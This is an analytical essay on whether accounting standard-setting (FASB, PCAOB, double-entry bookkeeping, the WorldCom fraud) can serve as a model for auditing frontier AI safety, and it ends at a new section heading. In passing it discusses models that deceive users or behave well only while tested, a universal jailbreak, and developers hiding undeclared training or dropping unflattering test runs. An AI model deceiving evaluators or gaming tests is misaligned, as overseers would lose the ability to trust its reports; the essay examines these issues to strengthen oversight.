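# Where the comparison between accounting standard-setting and AI safety standards breaks down

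## Accounting standard-setters and the proposals to copy them for AI safety

An accounting standard-setter writes the rules for what a company's financial report must contain and how the company measures the figures in it. In the United States, this is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit organisation whose rules are known as generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Companies in most other countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board in London. Since 2023, several authors have proposed a similar arrangement for AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would report on the dangers of their models under standards written by an independent board, and auditors would check the reports.

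The proposals start from a real similarity. Investors cannot check a company's finances for themselves, and the public cannot test a lab's unreleased AI models. Both rely on the organization that has the most to gain from a flattering report. Whether the system that helps investors would also serve the public depends on how accounting standard-setting works.

### Who does what in company accounting

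Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription to an online service and collects $300 on the first day. It could claim to have earned $300 this year, or $100. FASB, the standard-setter, has written revenue rules that settle the question for every company. They require the company to spread the income over the period in which it provides the service, so it reports $100. The company, called the preparer, applies the rules, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify the annual report. An independent accounting firm, the auditor, examines contracts, bank records and the company's internal controls, and gives an opinion on whether the report follows GAAP.

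Companies pay their own auditors, which has long raised worries about the auditors' judgement, so a fourth job is overseeing the auditors. Congress gave this job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The PCAOB registers, inspects, investigates and sanctions the firms that audit public companies, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a study of AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget.

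The PCAOB also writes standards, which are easily confused with FASB's. FASB's accounting standards govern what a company reports, while the PCAOB's auditing standards govern how the auditor checks it, such as how much evidence the auditor must gather before signing an opinion. A proposal to copy "accounting standards" for AI may mean either kind, and the two would do quite different things.

FASB is a private body whose standards get their authority from the SEC. Securities law lets the SEC set accounting standards itself, but since 1973 it has treated FASB's as authoritative. Sarbanes-Oxley set the criteria a private board must meet for this recognition, including that it be able to keep standards current and improve investor protection. The SEC reaffirmed FASB's status in 2003 and can still write the rules itself.

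FASB also works from a conceptual framework, a statement of what financial reports are for and of the six qualities that make information useful to their primary users (investors, lenders and other creditors).

- Relevance: the information could make a difference to a user's decision.
- Faithful representation: the description matches the thing it describes, and is as complete, neutral and free from error as the preparer can make it.
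- Comparability: a user can set one company beside another, or this year beside last year.
- Verifiability: knowledgeable and independent observers could broadly agree that the description is faithful.
- Timeliness: the information arrives while it can still affect a decision.
- Understandability: a reader with a reasonable knowledge of business can follow it.

FASB treats two of these qualities, relevance and faithful representation, as indispensable. The other four make information more useful but cannot make up for the lack of either. The qualities can also conflict. What a company paid for a building ten years ago is easy to verify but may be of little use to an investor, while an estimate of what the building would sell for today is more relevant but easier to dispute. Much of a standard-setter's work is choosing between such figures and holding every company to that choice.

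### What an AI standard would govern

The closest equivalent to accounts in AI safety is a set of documents that developers write about their own models. These documents draw on AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its user when telling the truth would lose it a reward. Developers publish the results in a system card, along with the model's limits and safeguards. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likens the system card to a drug's package insert. He adds that every major developer now also publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Since January 2026, he notes, California has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

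Some outsiders test models too. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives two examples from 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, which is a way round the model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request. The institute published the finding. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month's access to unreleased models at four developers.

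These outsiders work on terms that each developer negotiates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he left in 2024, said of the developers in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, "They kind of write their own rules." Cofone (2026) makes the same complaint about AI providers generally in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, arguing that they are taking over from regulators the job of setting standards for their own systems.

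Financial reports and AI transparency reports also differ in who signs them. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026), a set of conference slides, uses Microsoft as its example. Microsoft's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its annual report under Sarbanes-Oxley, while a responsible-AI officer signs its AI transparency report, which falls outside that certification. Yet the transparency report contains most of the detail about how Microsoft governs AI, and the annual report offers mostly superlatives on the subject.

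Public authorities have begun to put parts of a similar system in place for AI, starting with the auditors. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which they committed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to read what both report. The accord has no legal force and, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, contains no detailed technical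 standard for what the auditor must test. AI safety therefore has preparers and a small supply of auditors, but these measures still give the auditors no common standard to audit against.

### What each proposal would borrow

*You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (O'Reilly, 2023), an early proposal, would copy nearly all of the accounting system. It called for an AI equivalent of GAAP, an independent standards body to oversee it, SEC-style regulators to enforce it, and auditors with the power to investigate what companies disclose. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who later pursued the idea through the AI Disclosures Project, argued that if financial reporting rules told companies only to reflect their true financial condition, without specifying what that meant, each company would interpret the rule differently and nobody could compare the results. He thought AI principles were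 similarly vague. Dozens of organisations had promised to avoid unfair bias, but hardly any had explained what they would do if they found that a face-recognition system was less accurate for some skin colours.

O'Reilly proposes that standards start with whatever developers already measure for their own purposes. He draws on the history of accounting, which medieval merchants devised to keep track of their own ventures and regulators formalised much later. This approach is practical because a metric that a company uses to run its business already exists, and someone inside the company cares whether it is right. But a developer and the public may want different things from a safety test, whereas a merchant and his investor want to know much the same thing, whether the venture is making money. O'Reilly partly concedes this. He cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's remark that harms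 to society as a whole call for a longer view and broader measurement than companies usually undertake, and he allows that dangers such as the irreversible spread of a model may need rules ahead of industry practice. Those are among the dangers that a safety standard would most need to cover. O'Reilly also departs from the accounting model by proposing that the duty to disclose extend to companies much smaller than those listed on a stock exchange, and that reporting go beyond quarterly and annual reports to include, for example, a public ledger of incidents.

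NTIA collected ideas from public comments the following year, and the commenters were mostly interested in the auditors. They suggested oversight boards like the PCAOB to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. They also proposed that publicly listed companies assess their internal controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment, as happens now with controls over financial reporting. Auditors would disclose their terms of engagement and methods, because AI audits can be used to answer such different questions. The commenters also suggested closer collaboration between companies and regulators, and a federal regulator with authority across sectors. None of these five ideas is for a standard-setter like FASB. They rest on the assumption that somebody will write the standards, but leave open who. The warmest endorsement that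 NTIA quotes, which calls financial reporting "the gold standard", came from PwC, which sells audits. NTIA itself was more reserved, writing that the structure has its critics and has proved "relatively effective".

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) proposes a board to write standards for AI audits. In the 2024 version, Manheim, Martin and colleagues note that nobody would accept a business that set the accounting standards for its own books. Their main argument is that a permanent board is better than any fixed set of standards. A standard fitted to ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added image features. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which used a text model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no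 internal audit had tested. Fixed numerical limits are also a problem, because if a rule caps a risk score and compliance costs money, a developer has a reason to get as close to the cap as it can. A permanent board could revise its guidance as such cases arose, as FASB does when a new accounting question comes up.

Manheim and colleagues mistakenly treat FASB as an audit board and attribute to it the duty of auditors to report misstatements. In the United States, that duty comes from auditing standards, which the PCAOB sets for listed companies. They define an AI audit standard as one that governs how auditors conduct an audit, rather than what an AI system must do. The body they want therefore resembles the standards-writing side of the PCAOB more than it resembles FASB, and a developer could still be unsure what its system card has to contain.

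The paper also describes the purpose of an audit in two ways that are in tension. In one passage, an audit only establishes facts. An auditor may find that a company is insolvent because its debts exceed its assets, but that does not mean the company has failed the audit. Likewise, an auditor may find that a model lends itself to some kind of abuse and leave regulators to decide what follows. In a later passage, the board defines tests that models must pass, and development or release stops if they fail. FASB has no such power. It tells an insolvent company how to report its insolvency but does not close it down. A board that could stop a release would be closer to a drug regulator, and developers would have far more reason to fight over its membership and rules. Manheim and colleagues leave a coalition of developers, auditors and public bodies to decide how the board is funded and governed,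 and whether it would accredit auditors or run tests itself.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend a scale of assurance levels and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, as the SEC does for the PCAOB's. The body could hold auditors to account, by revoking their accreditation or by other means, and innovate as fast as the private sector. Demand for such a body has grown since the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?", though her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from a formal market in it.

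The overseer would find auditors' work harder to judge than the PCAOB does. A PCAOB inspector can check whether an audit firm had enough evidence that the accounts followed GAAP, because GAAP exists independently of both the firm and its client. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a developer by its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, and would let auditors define evaluation metrics and criteria where the developer's choices seem poor. That freedom makes sense while no better criteria exist, but two competent auditors could apply different criteria to the same developer and reach different conclusions, and an overseer would have trouble showing that either had done bad work.

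Gadinis makes the boldest claim for the comparison, that accounting "solved this exact problem fifty years ago." He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and a new AI regulator would too. He therefore looks for rules elsewhere, and finds that developers have already written many of them. On his account, the European Union's AI Act largely copied structures that companies had built first. But companies cannot give outsiders a reason to believe them. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to check its chief executive, but gave way when it tried. California has registered inspectors, but Gadinis asks what standard they are to inspect against. He wants a private board to write one and a corps of auditors to verify that each developer did what it requires. The board would be modeled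 on FASB and the IASB, which a 2001 reform separated from the profession that had run it. He prefers this to a Treasury plan for an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street. FINRA is also the model for a scheme by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes.

Gadinis is right that a standard is missing, and he sees more clearly than the others that an auditor has little to do without one. Two parts of his claim are weaker. A private board does not fully escape the White House, because FASB's standards bind companies through the SEC's recognition, and on Gadinis's reading the SEC is one of the agencies that now answer to the president. His date for when accounting solved the problem is also too early. FASB began work in 1973. When Enron failed in 2001, it had GAAP to follow and a leading firm, Arthur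 Andersen, to audit it, and Congress concluded that the arrangement also needed an overseer. If accounting has solved the problem, it took about thirty years and a scandal to get from the standard to all four jobs.

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, doubts that even the full set would be enough. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he criticizes a scheme in which government-licensed private verifiers compete to certify developers. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which were paid by the banks whose loan packages they rated. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to a competitor. Unlike auditors, who apply GAAP, each rating agency used its own methods, so the episode is partly an argument for a common standard.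 But a standard would not change who picks and pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who supported the state's new laws on evaluators, described the same conflict of interest to Jefferson Public Radio, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### How to test the comparison

An arrangement's success in company accounting is a reason to consider it for AI safety, but not enough reason to adopt it. FASB's rules, the auditor's opinion and the PCAOB's inspections each depend on some other condition to work. The test for each feature is to identify that condition and ask whether AI safety meets it. If it does, the feature should transfer. If it does not, the feature can transfer only in a changed form, and only if there is a substitute for the missing condition.

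FASB, a private board, cannot punish companies that ignore its standards. American listed companies follow them because the law requires them to file financial reports and the SEC expects those reports to follow GAAP. A private board's rules therefore bind companies only if there is a legal duty to report and a public authority recognises that board's rules. In the autumn of 2026, American AI safety meets these conditions only in part. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but no recognised board sets a standard for what the frameworks must contain. The White House accord creates neither a reporting duty nor such a standard. A legislature could provide both by statute, much as Congress did for accounting.

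There are other conditions that a legislature cannot create. FASB's rule for the $300 subscription works because everyone agrees on what a dollar is and a bank record shows that 300 of them arrived. The rule only has to set when the company may count them as revenue. A board for AI safety would have to decide how developers report whether a model is dangerous, and a statute cannot provide an agreed unit for measuring danger or a record to check the report against.

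## Conceptual analysis: what money and double-entry bookkeeping contribute

The dollar and the bank record serve different purposes in the subscription example. Money gives every item in a company's accounts a common unit, so the company can add its buildings to its bank balance and subtract its debts. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as equal debits and credits, so some kinds of error show up at once because the books don't balance. AI safety could have one without the other, since a developer could keep balanced books of something that has little to do with danger, or could express danger in a unit that nobody can check.

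### What a monetary unit allows

A bakery has $2,000 in the bank, an oven worth $5,000, flour worth $300 and a loan of $4,000. The oven and the flour share no physical quantity that matters to a lender, but valuing them in dollars shows that the bakery has $7,300 of assets, with $3,300 left for the owner after subtracting the loan. The lender can also compare the bakery's ratio of debts to assets, 55%, with that of a shipping company a thousand times its size.

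The figures come mostly from exchanges. The measurement chapter of FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2024) bases every figure on prices, on the ground that commercial activity consists largely of exchanges. When the bakery buys its oven, the $5,000 is an entry price for the bakery and an exit price for the manufacturer. Each has a record of the price, and they agreed on it despite their opposite interests, so it is more than a number in a convenient unit. FASB accepts such a price as fair unless there is evidence to the contrary, for instance that buyer and seller belong to the same group.

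The unit does not determine whether the oven is recorded at its cost or its selling price. The same choice arose with the ten-year-old building, and the IFRS Foundation's *Measurement*, a staff draft for the IASB, calls it choosing a measurement basis.

### What double entry catches and what it misses

A debit is an entry on the left side of an account and a credit is an entry on the right. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase liabilities (debts), revenue and equity (the owners' stake). The two sides balance because assets equal liabilities plus equity.

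*On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (Ellerman, 2014) treats each account as a pair of unsigned numbers, written [debit // credit]. Two pairs [x // y] and [w // z] are equal when x + z = y + w. A company with $15,000 of assets, $10,000 of debts and $5,000 of equity then has three accounts, [15,000 // 0], [0 // 10,000] and [0 // 5,000]. They add up to [15,000 // 15,000], which equals [0 // 0], or zero. Every properly recorded transaction also adds up to zero. If the company repays $800 of its loan, for example, it credits assets with 800 and debits liabilities with 800. Since zero plus zero is zero, the books still balance at the end of the year, and the bookkeeper can test them by adding up all the debits and all the credits, a procedure called the trial balance. Forgetting one side of the loan repayment would leave the totals $800 apart, and typing 80 instead of 800 on one side would leave them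 $720 apart.

Ellerman adds that a bookkeeper could get the same final figures from a single column of positive and negative numbers. The advantage of debits and credits is that they make slips easier for people to see. The trial balance compares one part of the records with another, so it cannot show whether either part matches what happened.

Suppose a small telephone company starts the year with $1,000 in cash from its owner. It collects $500 from customers and pays $100 to use another company's lines. The bookkeeper should debit expenses and credit cash for $100. If she debits equipment instead, as though the company had bought something that will last, the books look like this.

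| | $100 booked as an expense | $100 booked as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Equipment | $0 | $100 |
| **Total assets** | **$1,400** | **$1,500** |
| Owner's original stake | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit for the year | $400 | $500 |
| **Total equity** | **$1,400** | **$1,500** |

Both versions balance and show the same cash. The only differences are that one lists equipment that does not exist and reports an extra $100 of profit.

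WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, did this on a very large scale. It paid other carriers for access to their networks, and under GAAP it had to report these fees, its "line costs", as expenses. In the late 1990s it had signed long leases, many of which required it to pay whether or not it used the capacity. From about July 2000 its costs grew faster than its revenue. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, its senior managers first drew on reserves, amounts listed as liabilities to cover future bills. By cutting the reserves and the line costs by matching amounts, WorldCom raised its reported income by $828 million in the third quarter of 2000 and $407 million in the fourth. By April 2001 it could no longer hide enough of its costs this way, so it also started moving line costs into its asset accounts. The SEC's figures for the following five quarters are below.

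| Period | Line costs moved to assets | Reported income before tax | Actual income before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2001 | $771m | $988m | $217m |
| Second quarter 2001 | $560m | $159m | –$401m |
| Third quarter 2001 | $743m | $845m | $102m |
| Full year 2001 (including $941m in the fourth quarter) | $3,015m | $2,393m | –$622m |
| First quarter 2002 | $818m | $240m | –$578m |

In every row, reported income exceeds actual income by exactly the amount WorldCom moved. Each false reduction in costs was matched by an equal false increase in assets, so the trial balance did not reveal them. The transfers came to about $3.8 billion, and WorldCom has acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion in all since 1999. Even with the company's books, the SEC had to revise its figure for the 2001 loss, from $662 million in its *Complaint* of June 2002 to $622 million in the amended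 version.

Auditors have other checks that compare the books with something outside them. An auditor can ask a company's bank for the balance, which catches invented cash. That would not have exposed WorldCom's transfers, because WorldCom had paid the money to the other carriers. The auditor can also visit a warehouse and count the stock. The equivalent check at WorldCom was to ask to see the equipment, or at least the invoices for it, and the SEC found no documents that supported the transfers.

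Many accounting entries later reverse, which provides a further check. A company that reports a sale before the customer pays must later collect the cash or write off the debt. A company that books a cost as an asset must later charge it against profit as the asset wears out. If WorldCom had spread its $3.8 billion over ten years, it would have had to deduct about $380 million a year from later profits and hide still more costs to keep reported profits up. Releasing reserves could not raise profits indefinitely either, because WorldCom could release each reserve only once.

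A routine internal audit found the problem at WorldCom, the Mail & Guardian reported at the time. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, said that it had complied with its standards and that the company had withheld information. WorldCom had a common unit, balanced books, a detailed rule on line costs and a leading audit firm, and it still misreported its line costs for seven quarters. But the need to balance its books limited how it could cheat, because it could hide $3.8 billion of costs only by claiming $3.8 billion of assets, and an auditor can check whether an asset exists.

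### How settled accounting measurement is

Financial measurement is still unsettled, though proposals to copy accounting for AI tend to treat it as a solved problem. FASB adopted its current chapter on measurement only in July 2024. Critics had complained that the 1984 statement it replaced merely described what companies did and gave the board no basis for choosing between methods. The board considered requiring a single measurement system, which would have made accounts simpler and easier to compare, but decided to allow two. Under the entry price system, a company records what it paid and spreads that cost over the item's useful life. Under the exit price system, it estimates at each reporting date what the item would sell for. FASB chooses between them in each standard.

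The choice of how to measure an asset can hide large losses. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, recorded its long-term holdings at roughly what it had paid for them, as US rules allowed. Two investor groups told FASB that this had disguised billions of dollars in losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *FASB to publish final Conceptual Framework chapter this summer*.

Exit prices also pose difficulties, because most things a company owns are not for sale. When a company reports an item at fair value (the price market participants would pay for it), US and international standards sort the estimate into one of three levels by the evidence behind it.

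- Level 1: the item has a quoted price in an active market, as a listed share does.
- Level 2: there is other market evidence, such as the price of a similar bond.
- Level 3: the estimate depends on inputs that nobody can observe, as with a stake in a start-up whose shares have not changed hands for years. The company works out a price from assumptions about what a buyer would think.

FASB concedes that an estimate of an unobservable price "cannot be determined to be accurate or inaccurate." It can still be a faithful representation if the company labels it as an estimate, explains its limits, and chooses and applies a suitable method without error. This helps the proposals for AI, because it shows that accountants already write standards for figures nobody can verify. But a Level 3 estimate usually sits among figures backed by market prices, and when the company eventually sells the stake,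 the sale price shows what it was worth. Most estimates of how dangerous an AI model is would belong in Level 3, with no later sale to check them against.

Accountants barely try to measure some things. US rules generally require a company to treat research and development as an expense when it spends the money, because the benefits are uncertain. A drug company that spends $1 billion inventing a successful medicine therefore shows no asset for that research. If a rival then buys the company, the rival records the medicine as an asset at its estimated value. International standards require companies to record some development costs as assets once a project meets certain tests. An investor who wants to know what a company's inventions are worth has to look beyond the balance sheet.

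Theorists have argued for decades over whether accounting is measurement. The accounting theorists Raymond Chambers and Robert Sterling both wanted accounts based on current selling prices. Baker and Persson (2021), in *The Concept of Measurement in Financial Reporting*, accept Sterling's view of income as the change in a company's net assets, valued at selling prices, between two dates, after adjusting for what the owners put in or took out. But they doubt that working out a selling price is measurement, and conclude that accountants may only be assigning numbers to things. The selling price of an unsold building is a prediction about a sale, unlike a temperature, which exists whether or not anyone reads the thermometer.

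Scrimnger-Christian and Musvoto (2011), in *The Accounting Concept Of Measurement And The Thin Line Between Representational Measurement*, list Chambers and Yuji Ijiri among the writers who hold that accounting is measurement only if it measures some observable attribute. They reply that accounting developed under an older theory, in which one could simply suppose that a thing was a quantity. Accountants add the dollar values of different assets on that supposition and have never tested it. This may explain how they came to add the figures, but it does not show that the total means anything. Ijiri took the conventional practice as given in *Axioms and Structures of Conventional Accounting Measurement* (first published in 1965, reissued in 2018) and looked for a small set of axioms that would reproduce it.

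Investors use profit figures although scholars disagree about what profit is. A board for AI safety should likewise be able to adopt a convention without first settling what danger is. But accounting conventions apply to transactions that start with an agreed price and usually end in cash, and a convention for AI safety would need a substitute for both.

### Candidate units for AI safety

Suppose a developer must report how dangerous one model is in three respects: cyber misuse, where criminals use it to break into computers; biological misuse, where someone uses it to help make a weapon from a pathogen; and deception, where the model misleads its users or developer. A board could choose from at least three units of measurement.

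Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) repeats the usual case for using it as a measure: it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Legislators and regulators have used it to decide which models need attention. A 2025 US export rule set one of its thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

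Compute can also be added up, since two training runs of 10²⁵ operations make 2 × 10²⁵, but the total is only a quantity of computing. Nobody can divide 10²⁶ operations into a share for cyber misuse and a share for biological misuse. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the model may become less useful to a bioterrorist while the compute hardly changes. A model can also become more dangerous with little extra compute. Casper and colleagues note that a modest amount of further training can substantially change what a capable model can do. Compute is also a poor guide to deception, since a large model may be honest and a small one deceptive. A board could reasonably use compute to choose which developers must report, much as company law uses turnover or number of employees, but the reports themselves would need to contain something other than compute.

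A time horizon is a more direct measure of what a model can do. METR, an independent evaluator, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Horizons are given in hours, but they cannot be added. A model with a four-hour horizon on cyber tasks and a two-hour horizon on biology tasks does not have a six-hour horizon on anything. Four hours at a 50% success rate is also not comparable with four hours at 80%. Task length is a poor guide to harm, too, since a correct answer to one question about a pathogen might save an expert only a minute and still matter more than a week of competent programming. Time horizons do not measure deception at all, because deception concerns what a model tends to do. A longer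 horizon would make a deceptive model more worrying without showing that the model was deceptive.

Expected harm is the one unit of the three that could add up in principle. For each kind of harm, an assessor multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, and then sums the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

If there is a 10% chance this year that criminals use an AI model to cause $500 million of damage to computer systems, the expected loss is $50 million. The model might also help someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. If one expert puts the chance of this at 1 in 100,000, it adds $10 million, for a total of $60 million. If another puts it at 1 in 1,000, it adds $1 billion, for a total of $1.05 billion. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the total depends mostly on which expert the developer asked. Insurers can make such estimates for house fires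 because they have records of many fires. There is no comparable record for epidemics started with the help of an AI model, and a year without one would not show which expert was right.

Deception causes a different problem for the sum because its effect belongs in the probabilities of the other two losses, not in a third entry. A deceptive model might make a cyberattack or an epidemic more likely, and it might also behave well during the tests from which the experts derive those probabilities. Adding a separate line for deception would count some of the harm twice, but the other lines may be too low without it.

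Much of the use of money in accounts is that it lets gains offset losses. A company that loses $50 million in one division and makes $50 million in another has broken even, because it can pay for the loss with the gain. Even a reliable total for AI risk would not allow this. If a developer halves the risk of computer crime but raises the risk of an epidemic, the first change does not make up for the second, since different people suffer the two harms and one of them may be irreversible. A board could still ask for results on cyber misuse, biological misuse and deception side by side, each on its own scale, without adding them up.

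### Where AI could have a balancing check

The lack of a common unit does not by itself rule out double entry. Ellerman shows that books can balance in several units at once, although accounting textbooks often say they can't. His example is a small manufacturer that has $9,000 in cash, 40 finished widgets and 50 half-widgets (the parts it makes widgets from), and owes $10,000. He writes the assets as (9,000, 40, 50), the liabilities as (10,000, 0, 0) and the equity as the difference, (–1,000, 40, 50). Each position in the list balances separately. When the company uses 30 half-widgets to make 15 widgets, the bookkeeper records 30 half-widgets out and 15 widgets in, and the trial balance still works.

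One earlier attempt at such a system, which Ijiri published in the 1960s, had no balance-sheet equation, and its trial balance did not balance. Other accounting scholars accepted this as a consequence of mixing units, while Ellerman calls it a failed attempt. His algebra supports his view, but without money, his version cannot show whether a sale made a profit. After the manufacturer sells the 15 widgets for $100 each, its equity has gone up by $1,500 in cash and down by 30 half-widgets. Whether that is a profit depends on what a half-widget costs. At $40 each, the value implied by Ellerman's dollar version of the same accounts, the company has used up $1,200 of parts and made $300.

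Adding up therefore requires a common unit, but a balancing check requires only a stock that people can count and a record of what goes in and out. The manufacturer began with 50 half-widgets and used 30, so there should be 20 on the shelf. If there are only 15, somebody has to explain the other five.

AI developers have stocks like this in their chips, which are expensive physical objects that can each do only so much work in an hour. But before anyone can keep a ledger of that work, a standard has to define which work belongs to which model. Casper and colleagues have gone furthest with this, proposing seven principles for counting the cost and compute behind a model.

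- Count everything the developer spends on the technical work, including data preparation and training runs that it later discards. (Staff, general operations and the purchase of hardware fall outside their definition of development.)
- Leave out what others spent on open models and data that the developer obtained free. Regulators might still count anything that the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then deduct it.
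- Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count does not discourage it.
- Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, as when a developer buys answers from another company's closed model and cannot see the compute behind them. Casper and colleagues compare these with fair value estimates in company accounts.
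- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. Data written by people costs a lot of money and no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute.
- Update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or every six months.

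Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. The model had learned partly from the outputs of a more powerful one, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure did not include the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues call this reporting myopic. DeepSeek did state in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but no standard defined what "the cost of a model" had to include, and many readers took the figure for the full cost. The only other public guidelines that Casper and colleagues found came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under those guidelines, developers would count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues argue would let them leave out large parts of their work.

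FASB settles disputes like these, about where one project ends and another begins, which suggests that an accounting board's methods would suit compute quite well. Compute accounting would also share weak points with financial accounting. WorldCom moved costs into a category that did not reduce its profit, and a developer close to a threshold would have a similar reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, which the third principle exempts. Casper and colleagues recognise that the line between the two kinds of work is unclear and rely on the developer's written justification and on someone to audit it.

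The principles also lack a balancing check. A developer could report every item in the right category and leave out an entire training run, and nothing in the report would look wrong. Some version of the widget count could help. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips provides 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The developer declares how it used those chip-hours.

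| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 72 |
| Declared as training | 40 |
| Declared as serving customers | 22 |
| Declared as idle | 6 |
| **Total declared** | **68** |
| **Unexplained** | **4** |

Four million chip-hours is equivalent to about 5,600 chips running for the whole month. The chips might have been broken, the logs might have gaps, or the developer might have trained something it did not declare. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for chips in common use around 2024, the missing time amounts to nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations in the export rule, so a gap of this size would have to recur every month for about a year and a half to conceal a training run at that threshold.

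The check works only if the 72 million comes from somewhere other than the developer's own logs. An inspector could count the chips or compare the total with the manufacturer's sales records and the electricity bill. If the developer supplies every figure, it can write 10 million beside "idle" and the table will balance. A developer could also do the secret work on rented chips in someone else's data centre. But the data centre's owner would have a record of the rental, just as the oven manufacturer has a record of the bakery's purchase, and an auditor could compare the two sets of books.

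A chip-hour ledger can show that a developer has left out some of its computing. But as with WorldCom, the total can be correct even when a label is false. If the developer records 4 million hours of training as "serving customers", the ledger still accounts for every hour. To find out what the computing was for, an auditor would have to compare the declared hours with other evidence, such as how many requests customers sent and what they paid.

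Developers could keep a ledger of tests. If a developer's logs show that it started 1,200 runs of a deception test but its system card gives results for only 1,000, the developer needs to explain the other 200. The software may have crashed, or the developer may have dropped the runs that looked bad. A standard that required developers to account for every run would make it harder to report only the flattering ones, and it would not depend on agreement about how to measure danger.

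Double-entry bookkeeping would not check a safety score. Suppose a model deceives its user in 12% of the reported runs and the developer writes 3%. No other figure in the system card has to change, whereas WorldCom could not reduce its reported costs without inflating its assets or drawing down a reserve. A customer's unpaid bill also falls due eventually, and a missed payment can reveal a false entry, but a safety score has no due date. The model may deceive people unnoticed, or it may cause no visible harm for years, and both outcomes are compatible with either rate. An auditor with the transcripts could recount them and find the discrepancy. If the transcripts are missing or doctored, somebody has to run the test again, which settles the matter only if a repeated test gives much the same answer.

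## Measurement studies: how reliable AI evaluations are compared with audited accounts

Two research groups have put some of the same questions to the same AI models, so their results give a rough idea of how often a repeated test agrees with the original. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, each a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Three of the models and 14 of the benchmarks also appear in HELM, an earlier collection from Stanford. On ten of those benchmarks the two groups' results agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. On the other four the average was 0.25. Three models are too few for these figures to be precise. The results on the four benchmarks probably differed because HELM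 showed the models a few worked examples before each question and Desai and colleagues did not, so the models laid out their answers differently and the scoring software marked them differently. A reader who saw only the scores could not tell that the instructions had differed.

Accounting standards exist largely to remove differences like this one. Other errors in AI evaluations come from faulty questions, tests that measure the wrong thing, and models that react to being tested. A standard-setter would find some of these harder to remove.

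### Scoring rules

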